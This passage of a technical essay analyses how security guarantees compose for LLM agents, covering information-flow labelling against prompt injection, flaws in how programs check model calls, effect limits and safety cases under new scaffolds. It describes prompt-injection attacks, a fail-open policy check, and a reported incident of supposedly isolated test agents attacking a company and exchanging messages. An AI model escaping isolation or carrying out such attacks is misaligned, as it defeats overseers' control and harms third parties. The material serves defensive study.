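Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that defences against single weaknesses rarely combine into a secure system. For example, a model that never reveals its training data can still leak a document that the retrieval software should not have given it. Computer security researchers encountered a deeper version of this problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to build secure networks from machines already shown to be secure. Their systems had secret and public users, and a machine was secure if public users could learn nothing about the secret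 inputs, a property called noninterference. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that machines with such a property can leak when connected.

Two counting machines show how this can happen. Each receives secret messages and sends secret messages of its own, in numbers that nobody outside can predict. On request, it publishes whether the total received and sent is odd or even. This reveals nothing about the messages it received, because one more outgoing message would have reversed the answer.

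Now suppose the machines send all their secret messages to each other, and only the first also receives secret messages from outside. Both machines count every message that passes between them. If the first publishes "odd" and the second publishes "even" at the same moment, at least one secret message must have come from outside. A public user can therefore learn about the secret inputs by comparing two answers that are harmless separately.

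The leak depends on the second machine sending its messages back to the first. If it sent them elsewhere, its total would include messages that the first had not counted, and comparing the answers would reveal nothing. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback. They also found a way to connect systems with feedback while preserving noninterference.

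McLean explains why the Abadi–Lamport rule for combining contracts doesn't cover this case. The rule applies to properties that each individual run either has or lacks, but whether a system leaks depends on the whole set of possible runs. Public users learn nothing only if what they see could also have happened with different secret inputs, so removing possible runs can create a leak. For example, a machine that might respond in any way at all reveals nothing, but if it is restricted to runs that repeat every secret input to the public a moment later, it reveals everything, even though each of those runs was possible before. Connecting the counting machines in a loop likewise removed the runs that had kept their totals unrelated.

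Stronger definitions avoid the problem. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes restrictiveness, which holds for a connected system if it holds for every part. McLean's simpler alternative, separability, requires that any public behaviour could occur alongside any secret behaviour. Two separable systems remain separable when connected, even with feedback. The counting machines are not separable, because their public answers depend on the secret traffic. But separability also prevents public information from affecting what secret users see, and many systems need that flow.

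### A definition designed for composition

Cryptographers faced the same difficulty with protocols, the procedures by which computers exchange keys or sign documents. A protocol that is secure alone may fail when other protocols run alongside it. *Universally composable security* (Canetti, 2001) proposed a definition of security under which a protocol stays secure as a component of any system.

The definition compares two situations. In the first, the participants run the protocol while an attacker interferes. In the second, they give their inputs to a trustworthy third party, which carries out the task for them, and the attacker can do only what this arrangement allows. A program called the environment chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and communicates with the attacker throughout. The protocol is secure if, for every attacker in the first situation, there is an attacker in the second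 that makes the two situations practically indistinguishable to every environment.

The environment can be any larger system that uses the protocol. If some system behaved noticeably differently with the protocol than with the trusted party, that system would be an environment that could tell them apart. The definition therefore excludes failures that appear only when the protocol is connected to a larger system. An earlier version, *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (Canetti, 2000), covered signatures, encryption and key exchange.

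This definition is so strict that, without help such as a random string both parties trust, no two-party protocol meets it for commitment, the digital equivalent of putting a value in a sealed envelope.

The secrecy of the counting machines depended on no other machine having counted the same messages, a condition that their security property didn't mention. Canetti's definition avoids this gap by covering all surroundings from the start. Most capability bounds on a single call have the same gap as the counting machines. They cover every prompt in some set, but not a program that reads the reply, combines it with earlier ones and chooses the next prompt accordingly.

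### Three layers of contracts for an agent

In a May 2026 position paper, Bensalem and colleagues link the layers of their care robot in a chain of three contracts. A caregiver asks the robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water to those who need it.

- The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes its surroundings. If the caregiver has the authority to make the request, this layer guarantees that the plan includes only permitted rooms and follows the home's policies.
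- Using sensor data, the operational layer blocks the visit to one room, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor.
- The functional layer controls the movements. As long as conditions are acceptable and the speed limit applies, it guarantees that the robot collides with nobody and limits the force of its arm.

Each guarantee includes what the next layer assumes. The guarantees are probabilistic, because any layer can make mistakes. The probability that all three hold is

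p(U) × p(O given U) × p(F given U and O),

where U, O and F stand for the guarantees of the three layers. With the paper's illustrative figures, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857. The formula doesn't assume that failures are independent. If developers know only how often each layer succeeds overall, which the paper sets at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound still gives a minimum of 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

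The paper wrongly presents a third formula as another lower bound. The formula adds the chances that two layers fail together but ignores cases in which all three fail, so it gives an upper bound. Its result is 0.830, while the exact value for the same figures is 0.826. The exact value should also equal the 0.857 from the chain of probabilities, but it doesn't because the paper's illustrative inputs are inconsistent.

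Each layer covers a different kind of failure, so one can't make up for another. If the operational layer's success rate fell to 0.75, the guaranteed minimum would drop from 0.77 to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 would bring it back only to 0.73. Because all three layers have to succeed, correlated failures do less harm here than in a system that retries. For given failure rates, more runs succeed if the layers fail in the same runs.

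The paper requires a system to certify the plan before acting, the conditions after observing them, and the movements as they happen. It proves that three stages are necessary to meet these requirements. A design with fewer than three separately certified stages either misses a requirement or contains the three stages implicitly. Much of this result follows from how the requirements are worded, and the third requirement hardly applies to an agent that only writes database queries.

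The architecture itself is still a proposal, without experiments. Bensalem and colleagues call their formulas "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates", because nobody has a sound way to estimate the probabilities for an agent whose every step depends on earlier ones. The probabilities would also change under attack, and a developer who replaced the model would have to estimate them again. The paper cites tests in which language models failed to recognize 12% of requests outside their permitted domain, and 71% after adversarial rewording. The framework covers only single agents, and messages between agents would need another layer to check who authorized them.

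### What programs check when they call a model

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well existing programs enforce such contracts. The researchers studied 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI, with 13.4 million lines of code in total. They found 496 call sites, where the program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply.

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so the researchers needed an independent standard. They gave different parts of the analysis to separate AI agents:

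1. One agent described what each call had to achieve, without mentioning how the program did it.
2. Another saw only this description and listed the constraints that the call needed. It included a constraint only if it could give an example of a failure that would be possible without it.
3. A third, which did not see that list, extracted the constraints that the code enforced.
4. A fourth compared the two lists.

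Three of the researchers reviewed the results, fully or by sample, and made 17,428 judgments.

The programs fully enforced 37% of the 2,699 constraints that the calls needed. They covered another 39% only for some values or paths and enforced 4% too late or too weakly. They had no code for 15%, and for the remaining 5% their code allowed what the constraint forbids. Although 82% of call sites had checks both before and after the call, only 26 of the 492 sites that the researchers could assess (5.3%) met every constraint, and the median site met a third of its constraints.

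The 5.3% figure is a harsh measure of quality, since a single minor omission fails a site. But it is relevant to compositional proofs, which fail if any guarantee they rely on is missing.

Programs often checked the form of a reply but not its meaning. STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". A lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. Constraints in the prompt were weaker still, because in 67% of cases the program never checked whether the model had complied.

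Gemini CLI shows how one weak contract can disable others. An optional component asks a model whether a proposed action follows the security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the component allows the action. Two later safeguards would block the action if they received an error, but they receive an ordinary approval instead.

The researchers found no exploitable path to harm for 83% of the 1,697 unmet constraints. For 114 of the rest, enforcement would have blocked or narrowed an attack. The researchers traced these 114 to 60 underlying faults and triggered 38 of the faults in tests. Small patches that enforced the missing constraints stopped the original attack in all 38 cases, although 15 of the patches left some risk.

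In 15 of the 22 cases that the researchers could not trigger, the model or the service running it refused to produce the harmful reply. A developer who switches to another model may lose that protection. The trigger tests used only one model. The list of needed constraints reflects the researchers' judgment, though reviewers who had not seen the code agreed closely about it.

### Contracts about capabilities

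The patches worked because a program can check conditions such as whether a proposed action is on a permitted list, but a capability bound often requires a guarantee that no program can check from a single message.

Suppose the shop also has a payroll database, and its validator allows only queries for average pay over at least ten people. The model queries the average pay of all 20 warehouse staff, which is $31,000, and then the average without the manager, which is $30,000. The totals are $620,000 and $570,000, so the manager earns $50,000. The validator met its contract both times, since each query covered at least ten people.

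The validator could keep a log and refuse the second query, or add noise to the answers and stop once they use up a differential-privacy budget. The guarantee would then cover the whole series of queries. No comparable measure exists for progress towards a plan to break into a company's network. The steps might include looking up a software version, explaining an error message and writing a short script, which are all part of ordinary maintenance.

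"This message contributes nothing to a forbidden plan" is not a usable guarantee, because we can't check it by looking at the message alone. It means that the plan would have gone just as well without the message, so checking it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Deciding whether a system leaks information requires the same kind of comparison.

The assumptions in a capability contract can be just as hard to check. For example, the proof about multiplying twenty-digit numbers would have to exclude prompts that contain most of the working. Writing the bound as a contract makes that assumption explicit, but a program enforcing it would have to recognize partial results in any format.

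A definition modelled on Canetti's would compare the model with a harmless substitute and require that no scaffold achieve noticeably more with the model than with the substitute. This is easy to prove for a deterministic model that answers only the 10,000 questions in the long-multiplication example, because a 10,000-row table gives the same answers. A scaffold can still multiply large numbers with the table, so the bound limits what the model adds beyond the table rather than what the system can do. For a model that accepts any text, the natural substitute is an older model, and testers can compare the two only in the scaffolds they try.

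Contracts work best for capabilities that are effects at an interface, such as deleting data. In the shop's first system, the validator and the database rule out deletion even if a far more capable model replaces the current one, but they do not limit what that model could work out from the orders it is allowed to read.

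## Can the whole system be bounded without trusting the model?

The online shop's validator stops the model from deleting data, even though nobody can predict what the model will write. A system-level bound extends this approach to the whole system. Developers assume that the model may output any text, then prove a limit from the code, permissions and hardware around it.

A proof about a bare model has the form "this model never achieves G", whereas a system-level bound has the form "whichever model we use, this system never does E". Because the system-level bound covers every possible model, it still holds after fine-tuning, new prompts or even a change of model. But for the same reason, it cannot show that the system is unable to answer a question with a fixed answer, since one of those possible models writes that answer in its first reply.

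For this reason, most system-level bounds limit the system's effects on the world but not what it can work out. Suppose a model can read the shop's accounts, but the system has no connection to the bank. The model may work out how to hide a theft, but the system cannot make a payment.

### Tracking the influence of data

An agent that reads web pages and emails may obey instructions hidden in them, a problem called prompt injection. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes LLMbda, a small agent programming language that limits the damage. Every value carries a label, such as "untrusted" or "secret", and each result inherits the labels of everything that influenced it.

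Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and then pay a supplier:

1. The program copies its conversation with the model and adds the web page to the copy, which makes the copy untrusted.
2. The model writes a summary in the copy. The summary is untrusted too, and so is anything computed by code in the reply.
3. The program discards the copy and returns to the original conversation, which is still trusted.
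4. The payment tool checks the label on the account number. It accepts a number from the user's request but refuses one from the page.

The interpreter, which runs the agent's code, also labels data based on the decisions that led to it. If a program writes an email only when a secret bank balance is high, the email reveals something about the balance without mentioning it, so the interpreter treats the email as secret.

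The main theorem is a form of noninterference, the property that the two counting machines lost when they were connected. Model output is partly random, so noninterference here means that two runs that differ only in their secret data give each public result with the same probability. The theorem also shows that untrusted data cannot influence results that the system labels as trusted.

The one exception is that a secret may affect whether the program finishes. If both runs always finish, the probabilities of their public results are exactly equal. If one run fails to finish 10% of the time and the other 20%, the statistical distance between their public results, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 0.15, the average of the two failure rates. These small leaks could add up if an outside program reran the agent many times, so Garby and colleagues put the agent's retry loop inside the language,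 where the labels cover it.

The proof uses a second interpreter that exists only in the mathematics. As soon as the label turns secret, this interpreter skips the computation and returns an empty result. It never uses the secret, so it gives the same public results for both runs. It also produces each public result at least as often as the real interpreter does. The probabilities in both real runs therefore have the same upper bound, and they can differ only because some runs fail to finish.

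The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during the run. Its one assumption about the model is that the probabilities of each reply depend only on the current conversation. That assumption would fail if the company running the model secretly carried information from one conversation to another.

### What the computer checked

Garby and colleagues wrote both the proofs and the interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also proved that the interpreter's results have the probabilities the theory predicts. As far as they know, the interpreter is the first program for running an LLM agent that is itself the subject of machine-checked security theorems.

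The proof doesn't cover the code that sends requests over the network, and treats it as an unknown function that returns text. The theory also assumes that all data sources are inside the program, but a real agent uses outside websites and databases. A developer has to label those sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. If someone labels a public web page as trusted, the theorem is still true, but the agent may act on whatever the page contains.

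Strict tracking would block many ordinary requests, so the language includes a command called endorse, which marks untrusted data as trusted. For example, when the model sorts an email into one of eight fixed categories, the program can endorse the chosen category. The email's author can influence which category the model chooses but cannot insert any other text. A second theorem shows that endorsement never weakens the protection of secrets.

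On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, an agent called Randori first practises its plan in a simulated bank, where all data are trusted, and then carries out the finished plan. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs with three models.

Label tracking accounts for only part of this result. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan. Fixing the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data was enough to stop these attacks.

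The two successful attacks were on the same task. The user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the file contained false instructions. The agent had endorsed the file's contents, as the task required. Without endorsement, the system blocked the attack.

In Randori, the model decides what to endorse when it writes the plan. If a plan contains endorsements, its protection against untrusted data therefore depends on the model's judgment, though the protection of secrets does not.

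### Following an action to its effect

Labels inside one program do not help if another program loses them. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a payment of 5,000 to "merchant 9". A gateway approves the payment, and a second component replaces the merchant's name with an account number. The last component receives an account number and a valid signature but can't verify that the account belongs to the merchant. *CONTINUITY* therefore requires a signed confirmation from a trusted directory.

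They list seven conditions that are together sufficient for a limit on effects:

1. The task starts with a signed grant from a trusted authority, which sets out what the system may do.
2. Earlier components guarantee everything that later ones assume.
3. Protected details, such as the recipient of a payment, stay the same unless a trusted source confirms the change.
4. No component gains authority without a new grant. Untrusted data can fill in a protected detail only with a permit for that exact value.
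5. The final approval covers the exact action that the system carries out.
6. Immediately before the action, the last component checks that the approval is still valid and unused.
7. Every route to a protected effect passes through such a final check.

If all seven hold, every protected effect has a complete record that links it to the original grant, even if the model is hostile. The proof is by induction over the components, like the proofs about contracts, and assumes nobody can forge signatures.

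Zheng and Yang built a prototype and tested it with 2,560 simulated attacks. None caused a harmful effect. A simpler system, with a gateway and a final approval but no check on what happened between them, allowed harm in 65.6% of cases.

The researchers acknowledge that these figures do not estimate how often real attacks would succeed. They inserted the harmful actions directly instead of running a language model. The attacks came from 32 templates in four settings, with 20 variants of each template that differed in details such as names and amounts. The researchers, who founded the company ZAST.AI, proved their theorems on paper. They tested the prototype's roughly 1,500 lines of core code but did not prove that the code matches the theory.

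### Turning a resource cap into a bound

A cap on calls, tokens or computing time is easy to enforce outside the model, but by itself it limits only the amount of work. It bounds capability only if there is also a proof that the task needs more work than the cap allows.

Some lower bounds hold for every possible model because the task depends on information the model does not have. If a lock has a random four-digit code and allows three tries, no system can open it by guessing with a probability above 3 in 10,000. Or suppose a secret is one of a billion equally likely numbers, and a system may ask 20 yes-or-no questions about it. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences of answers, or about a million, and each leads to one final guess, so no system can be right more than about 0.1% of the time.

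These are true capability bounds, but they hold only if the system has no other source of information. The total information conveyed also grows with use. One choice among eight email categories conveys at most three bits, so 100 such choices could convey up to 300 bits.

Other lower bounds, such as the minimum length of a chain of thought, depend on the type of model. They no longer apply if a tool can do the work, so the cap has to include the tool's computing time. The developer then needs a lower bound for computation in general, and mathematicians have proved very few strong ones. For a task like finding a software flaw, there is no useful minimum, because a model may have memorized the flaw from its training data.

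Caps on effects are simpler because many effects add up. If a payment tool allows at most ten payments a day of up to $100 each, the system cannot spend more than $1,000 a day, no matter how the model plans. The developer doesn't need to know how difficult any task is.

### Proofs that include a model of the world

A payment limit covers only what happens inside the payment software. Guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that a group of researchers defined in 2024, aims to extend such proofs to physical and social effects. It has three parts:

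- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system decides once a minute whether to run a pump that fills a water tank. In the world model, the pump raises the water by at most 2 cm a minute, the water never rises while the pump is off, and the sensor is accurate to within 1 cm. According to the specification, the water must never rise above 300 cm.

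A simple filter can guarantee this by turning off the pump whenever the sensor shows more than 297 cm. At a reading of 297 or lower, the true level is at most 298, so after another minute it is at most 300. At any higher reading, the pump is off and the level cannot rise. If the water starts at or below 300 cm, it therefore stays there, whatever the AI system requests. This proof applies to the real tank only if the world model is correct. If the world model leaves out rain falling into the tank, the water can rise above 300 cm.

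Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models for the harms that matter most. One proposal is to prove that the DNA a machine produces is harmless, which would require a model of that DNA's effects on the human body. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the necessary biology to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and points out that much of human RNA is still unexplained. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a cell with unusually few genes.

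Even a perfect model of biology would need accurate data about the particular body. Writing the specification can be just as difficult. A genuine photograph may inform people in one article and mislead them in another, so nobody can write a rule for misinformation that refers only to the photograph. Someone also has to check that the machine in use is the one the proof describes.

Advocates reply that engineers can design a new system that is easy to verify instead of verifying an existing one. The world model doesn't have to predict everything exactly. The proof about the tank, for example, needed only an upper limit on how fast the water rises. Advocates also expect AI systems to do much of the work of finding proofs.

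*Provably Safe AI* describes an early example, which the speaker calls a toy. Researchers trained a network to add numbers, and an automated tool turned what it had learned into a Python program. They used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the program's algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. The example shows how a developer could replace a network with code that people can verify, but addition has an exact specification, unlike most of the harms under discussion.

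These replies are convincing for tanks and payment systems, where engineers know safe limits. For DNA, the developer could restrict the machine to an approved list of sequences. It may be possible to prove that the machine follows the list, but experts would still have to judge whether each sequence is harmless. Better automatic provers would not solve this, because they help only with the verifier, not with the other two parts.

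Recent progress has come mainly where the world is small or consists of software. The tools for verifying networks in closed loops handle simple physical systems with a few variables. Randori's bank account is simulated inside the program, and the payments in Zheng and Yang's tests take place only in the computer's memory, so neither result required a model of people or nature.

### Is the boundary in the right place?

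All these proofs assume that the system can affect the world only through the channels they describe. This is the seventh condition in Zheng and Yang's list. When they added a route around the final check, 24 of their 128 types of simulated attack caused harm again, although every other safeguard still worked. Several tools may be able to produce the same effect, so they advise developers to look for every route to an effect instead of relying on a list of tool names.

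The boundary also includes isolation between agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

A limit on what one isolated agent can do would not have applied to that group. If each agent may make 1,000 calls, 1,200 agents that share their results can make 1.2 million calls towards the same goal. A system-level cap therefore has to count all agents' calls together, unless the developer can prove the agents are isolated.

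### What the limits cost

Strict controls can make an agent much less useful. Garby and colleagues compared Randori with CaMeL, an earlier defence against prompt injection that also tracks the sources of data. Each agent attempted 16 banking tasks three times, without any attacks:

| Agent | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
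| Randori without endorsement | Not reported | 26 of 48 |
| CaMeL with its policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL with its policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

CaMeL completed only about half as many tasks with its checks on as with them off. Randori avoided most of this loss through endorsement, but endorsement also made the two successful attacks possible. These success rates come from only 16 different tasks, so they are uncertain by about 19 to 27 percentage points in either direction.

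Better engineering may not remove the conflict entirely. A user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants untrusted data to determine a payment, which a strict policy forbids.

The approach also moves trust from the model to other parts of the system. Zheng and Yang's guarantee depends on the secret keys, the final checks, the code that checks the records, and the directory that links merchants to accounts. If the directory lists the wrong account, the money goes to the wrong place even though the record is complete and valid. These parts are much smaller than a language model, so people can test them thoroughly and may be able to verify the code, but no proof can establish that a directory entry is correct.

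Finally, none of these proofs covers what people do after reading the model's output. Zheng and Yang explicitly exclude harmful text and bad recommendations. If a model convinces an employee that a false invoice is genuine, the employee may authorize the payment, and every later check will find a valid authorization.

Some harms, such as dangerous scientific advice, come from the text itself, so limiting the system's tools does not prevent them. The developer would have to restrict what the system can show people. A program that can show only one of eight approved answers would be easy to verify, but few people would want it as an assistant.

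## What can a safety case claim when the scaffold may change?

A developer who sells a general assistant cannot restrict it to a few approved answers, and customers keep building new scaffolds around it. An inability argument for such a model has to cover scaffolds that did not exist when the developer tested the model.

### The premises that scaffolding threatens

The standard inability argument of Clymer and colleagues has six premises. Much of the evidence comes from a red team, a group of testers who act as attackers. The testers use proxy tasks, safe tests that stand in for a dangerous activity.

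| Premise | How a new scaffold could affect it |
|---|---|
| The red team has identified strategies for causing the harm. | It could make other strategies practical, such as one that takes thousands of calls. |
| A system that fails the proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies. | It could take over the step that the proxy tasks test. |
| The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning. | It cannot change this result, because the test has already taken place. |
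| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's ability at these tasks. | It could get the model to succeed by a method that the training examples did not include. |
| The system stays incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. | It is itself a modification. |
| The red team finds strategies about as well as users and AI systems do. | It could come from any of the users, who together try far more designs than the red team. |

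Clymer and colleagues give an example of how a proxy task can become uninformative. To judge whether a system could earn money and copy itself across the internet, testers might ask it to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. If the model fails because it can't complete the sign-up form, a user can open the account by hand, so testers learn nothing from the failure about the rest of the strategy. A proxy task is more informative if it tests a step that no person or ordinary program could easily take over.

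Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out an ability if the training examples are too few or too similar. Clymer and colleagues add that researchers do not yet have a good understanding of when the method works.

They also concede that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task, and they offer two remedies. The developer can monitor progress in scaffolding and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, but this works only if nobody else has the weights. Or the developer can demonstrate a margin of safety by showing that the model falls too far short of the ability needed to cause harm for better scaffolds to close the gap. Testers can estimate this margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can solve only simplified exercises, the margin is the difference in difficulty between those exercises and a real attack.

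### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for cyberattacks. In their example, a technical non-expert uses an AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system does not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher. The evidence comes from capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player searches a practice system for a hidden string. Ideally, experiments with people establish what skill level each score corresponds to.

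At the testing stage, the template calls for separate tests of agents, because someone with technical skills could turn the model into an agent that achieves more than they could by chatting with it. To represent sophisticated attackers, testers have to match the state of the art in elicitation. They fine-tune the model, give it tools such as a web browser, build scaffolds around it, and keep revising the set-up until further work brings little gain.

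They can also watch agent benchmark leaderboards and the forums where programmers share their work, in case someone finds a better technique. Because some people keep their improvements secret, Goemans and colleagues recommend thresholds low enough that a gain in real-world performance would not necessarily make the system dangerous, but they do not specify how low.

After release, the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, revises the safety case when circumstances change and keeps an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

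The template is weakest on scaffolds that nobody has invented yet. It assumes without evidence that the only important causes of failed elicitation are insufficient effort by the testers and deliberate underperformance by the model. But a team that uses every known technique on a model that is not deliberately underperforming can still miss capabilities that a later scaffold will elicit, and only the low threshold guards against this.

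*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and argues that nobody can assess a model's safety separately from the prompts, tools and working practices around it. Wider access to tools invalidates earlier evidence, and a company that builds on someone else's model may not know when that model changes.

They therefore propose conditional claims, which state the context, the limits of the developer's control and the assumed capabilities. They also want safety cases to specify what should trigger an update. If someone added a tool that the claim does not mention, a reader could then see that the claim no longer applies, a warning that a proof about a bare model lacks.

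### One claim in two forms

The simplest inability claim would be "The model cannot break into a well-defended server." A conditional version might be "Any system that uses our agent program with a web browser, a code interpreter, at most one megabyte of notes and at most 1,000 calls per attempt will break into a well-defended server in at most 1% of attempts."

| Condition | Evidence that would support the claim | Who can enforce the condition |
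|---|---|---|
| Our agent program | Tests of the strongest configurations that the program allows | The developer, if customers can reach the model only through this program |
| A browser and a code interpreter | A search for every other route to the same effects, and tests with both tools switched on | Whoever runs the tools |
| One megabyte of notes | Tests in which the system can use all of this space | The developer, but only for notes on its own servers |
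| 1,000 calls per attempt | Success rates at 10, 100 and 1,000 calls | The developer, if it can tell which calls belong to the same attempt |
| At most 1% of attempts | Repeated failures in independent tests | Nobody, because this is a prediction about the system rather than a rule |

The last condition needs many tests. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 straight failures support the 1% limit with about 95% confidence. A limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

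These figures apply only to the configurations and servers tested, whereas the claim covers the best configuration in the class. The developer can test every configuration if the agent program has only 200, but if customers may write any program, the developer can test only the ones its staff think of. A 1% limit may also be too weak for a popular product, since 10,000 attempts at that rate would produce about 100 break-ins. The claim therefore also needs a limit on the total number of attempts.

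The conditional claim also depends on restrictions, which makes it what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument rather than a pure inability argument. It needs evidence that users and AI systems cannot evade the restrictions. For example, a developer who limits each customer to 1,000 calls must show that a customer can't get 10,000 by opening ten accounts.

### Hosted models and released weights

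A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests. The developer can read the requests, count them, refuse some and shut the model down. But a customer who writes the scaffold can keep notes elsewhere, run code the model writes on another computer and combine its replies with those of other companies' models. The developer can therefore enforce the limit on calls much better than the limits on tools and memory. To enforce all three, it would have to make customers use its own agent program and prevent them from continuing the work elsewhere, which many would not accept.

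If a developer releases the weights, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model, run it in any scaffold and call it as often as their resources allow. Nobody can enforce the conditions in the table, so the developer can make only the simple claim, and that claim has to hold indefinitely. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take an open-source system offline, because people can copy and redistribute it, and they conclude that its safety case may need more foresight. The developer of a hosted model is in the same position if someone steals the weights.

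### What companies promise about scaffolding

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats a one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on its capabilities because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they are. It has also treated models as past a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. Its highest tier of cyber risk includes a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, so this threshold already applies to more than the bare model.

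OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. A new type of scaffold could be one of those conditions. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk.

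The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the original 2023 rules included a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold and an example elicitation budget of 1% of computing power. In 2024 the company replaced these figures with a requirement to match the efforts expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further research would affect the results. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about the precise buffer.

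The 2024 version also required a new assessment after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a phrase broad enough to include scaffolds. The current policy, in force since July 2026, has no such trigger and sets no standard for elicitation or scaffolding. Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models. It must publish an extra analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier models. Anthropic would therefore normally not address a better scaffold for an existing model until the next regular report.

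Google DeepMind was one of the first four companies to publish a safety framework. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that these frameworks commonly identified dangerous capabilities, set thresholds that call for additional safeguards, and explained how the company would measure the capabilities.

### How long a margin lasts

Supporters of inability arguments think that margins and periodic re-testing can keep the arguments valid. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2 unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and they count tests of dangerous capabilities as strong evidence when the margin is large. For closer cases, Buhl and colleagues suggest extrapolating past trends to forecast how much scaffolds and other improvements will add to a model's capabilities after release. If the forecast capabilities stay far enough below the dangerous level, the developer can rely on the inability claim until the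 next test.

The case against this approach is that the set of possible scaffolds is open-ended, so past gains are a poor guide to the next one. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 40% on a test suite, its model scores 15%, and better scaffolds have been raising scores by half each year. At that rate, the model would reach about 34% after two years and pass the threshold in the third. But OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings. The same proportional gain would take this model to 43% at once, and a developer that re-tests every six months could miss the change for most of that time.

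The required level of certainty makes this worse. In an illustrative safety case, which they do not claim would be sufficient, Buhl and colleagues cap the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people at one in ten million per year. A forecast of scaffolding progress could hardly justify that much confidence unless the model was very far from being able to cause such an event.

The objection is therefore much stronger for frontier models than for weak ones. Clymer and colleagues expect that systems able to automate half of all cognitive work will already have some dangerous capabilities, and rate inability arguments as weak for models at that level. Anthropic similarly expects that a case against sabotage by its models may rely heavily on their limited capabilities at first, but will later need monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how the models behave. OpenAI announced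 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released, so it could no longer make an inability argument for that risk.

How well re-testing works also depends on whether the developer can act on the result. If the model is hosted, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it, so a margin only has to last until the developer has run the next test and responded to it. If the weights have been released, a later test can show that the margin is gone, but the developer can't restore it or recall the copies.
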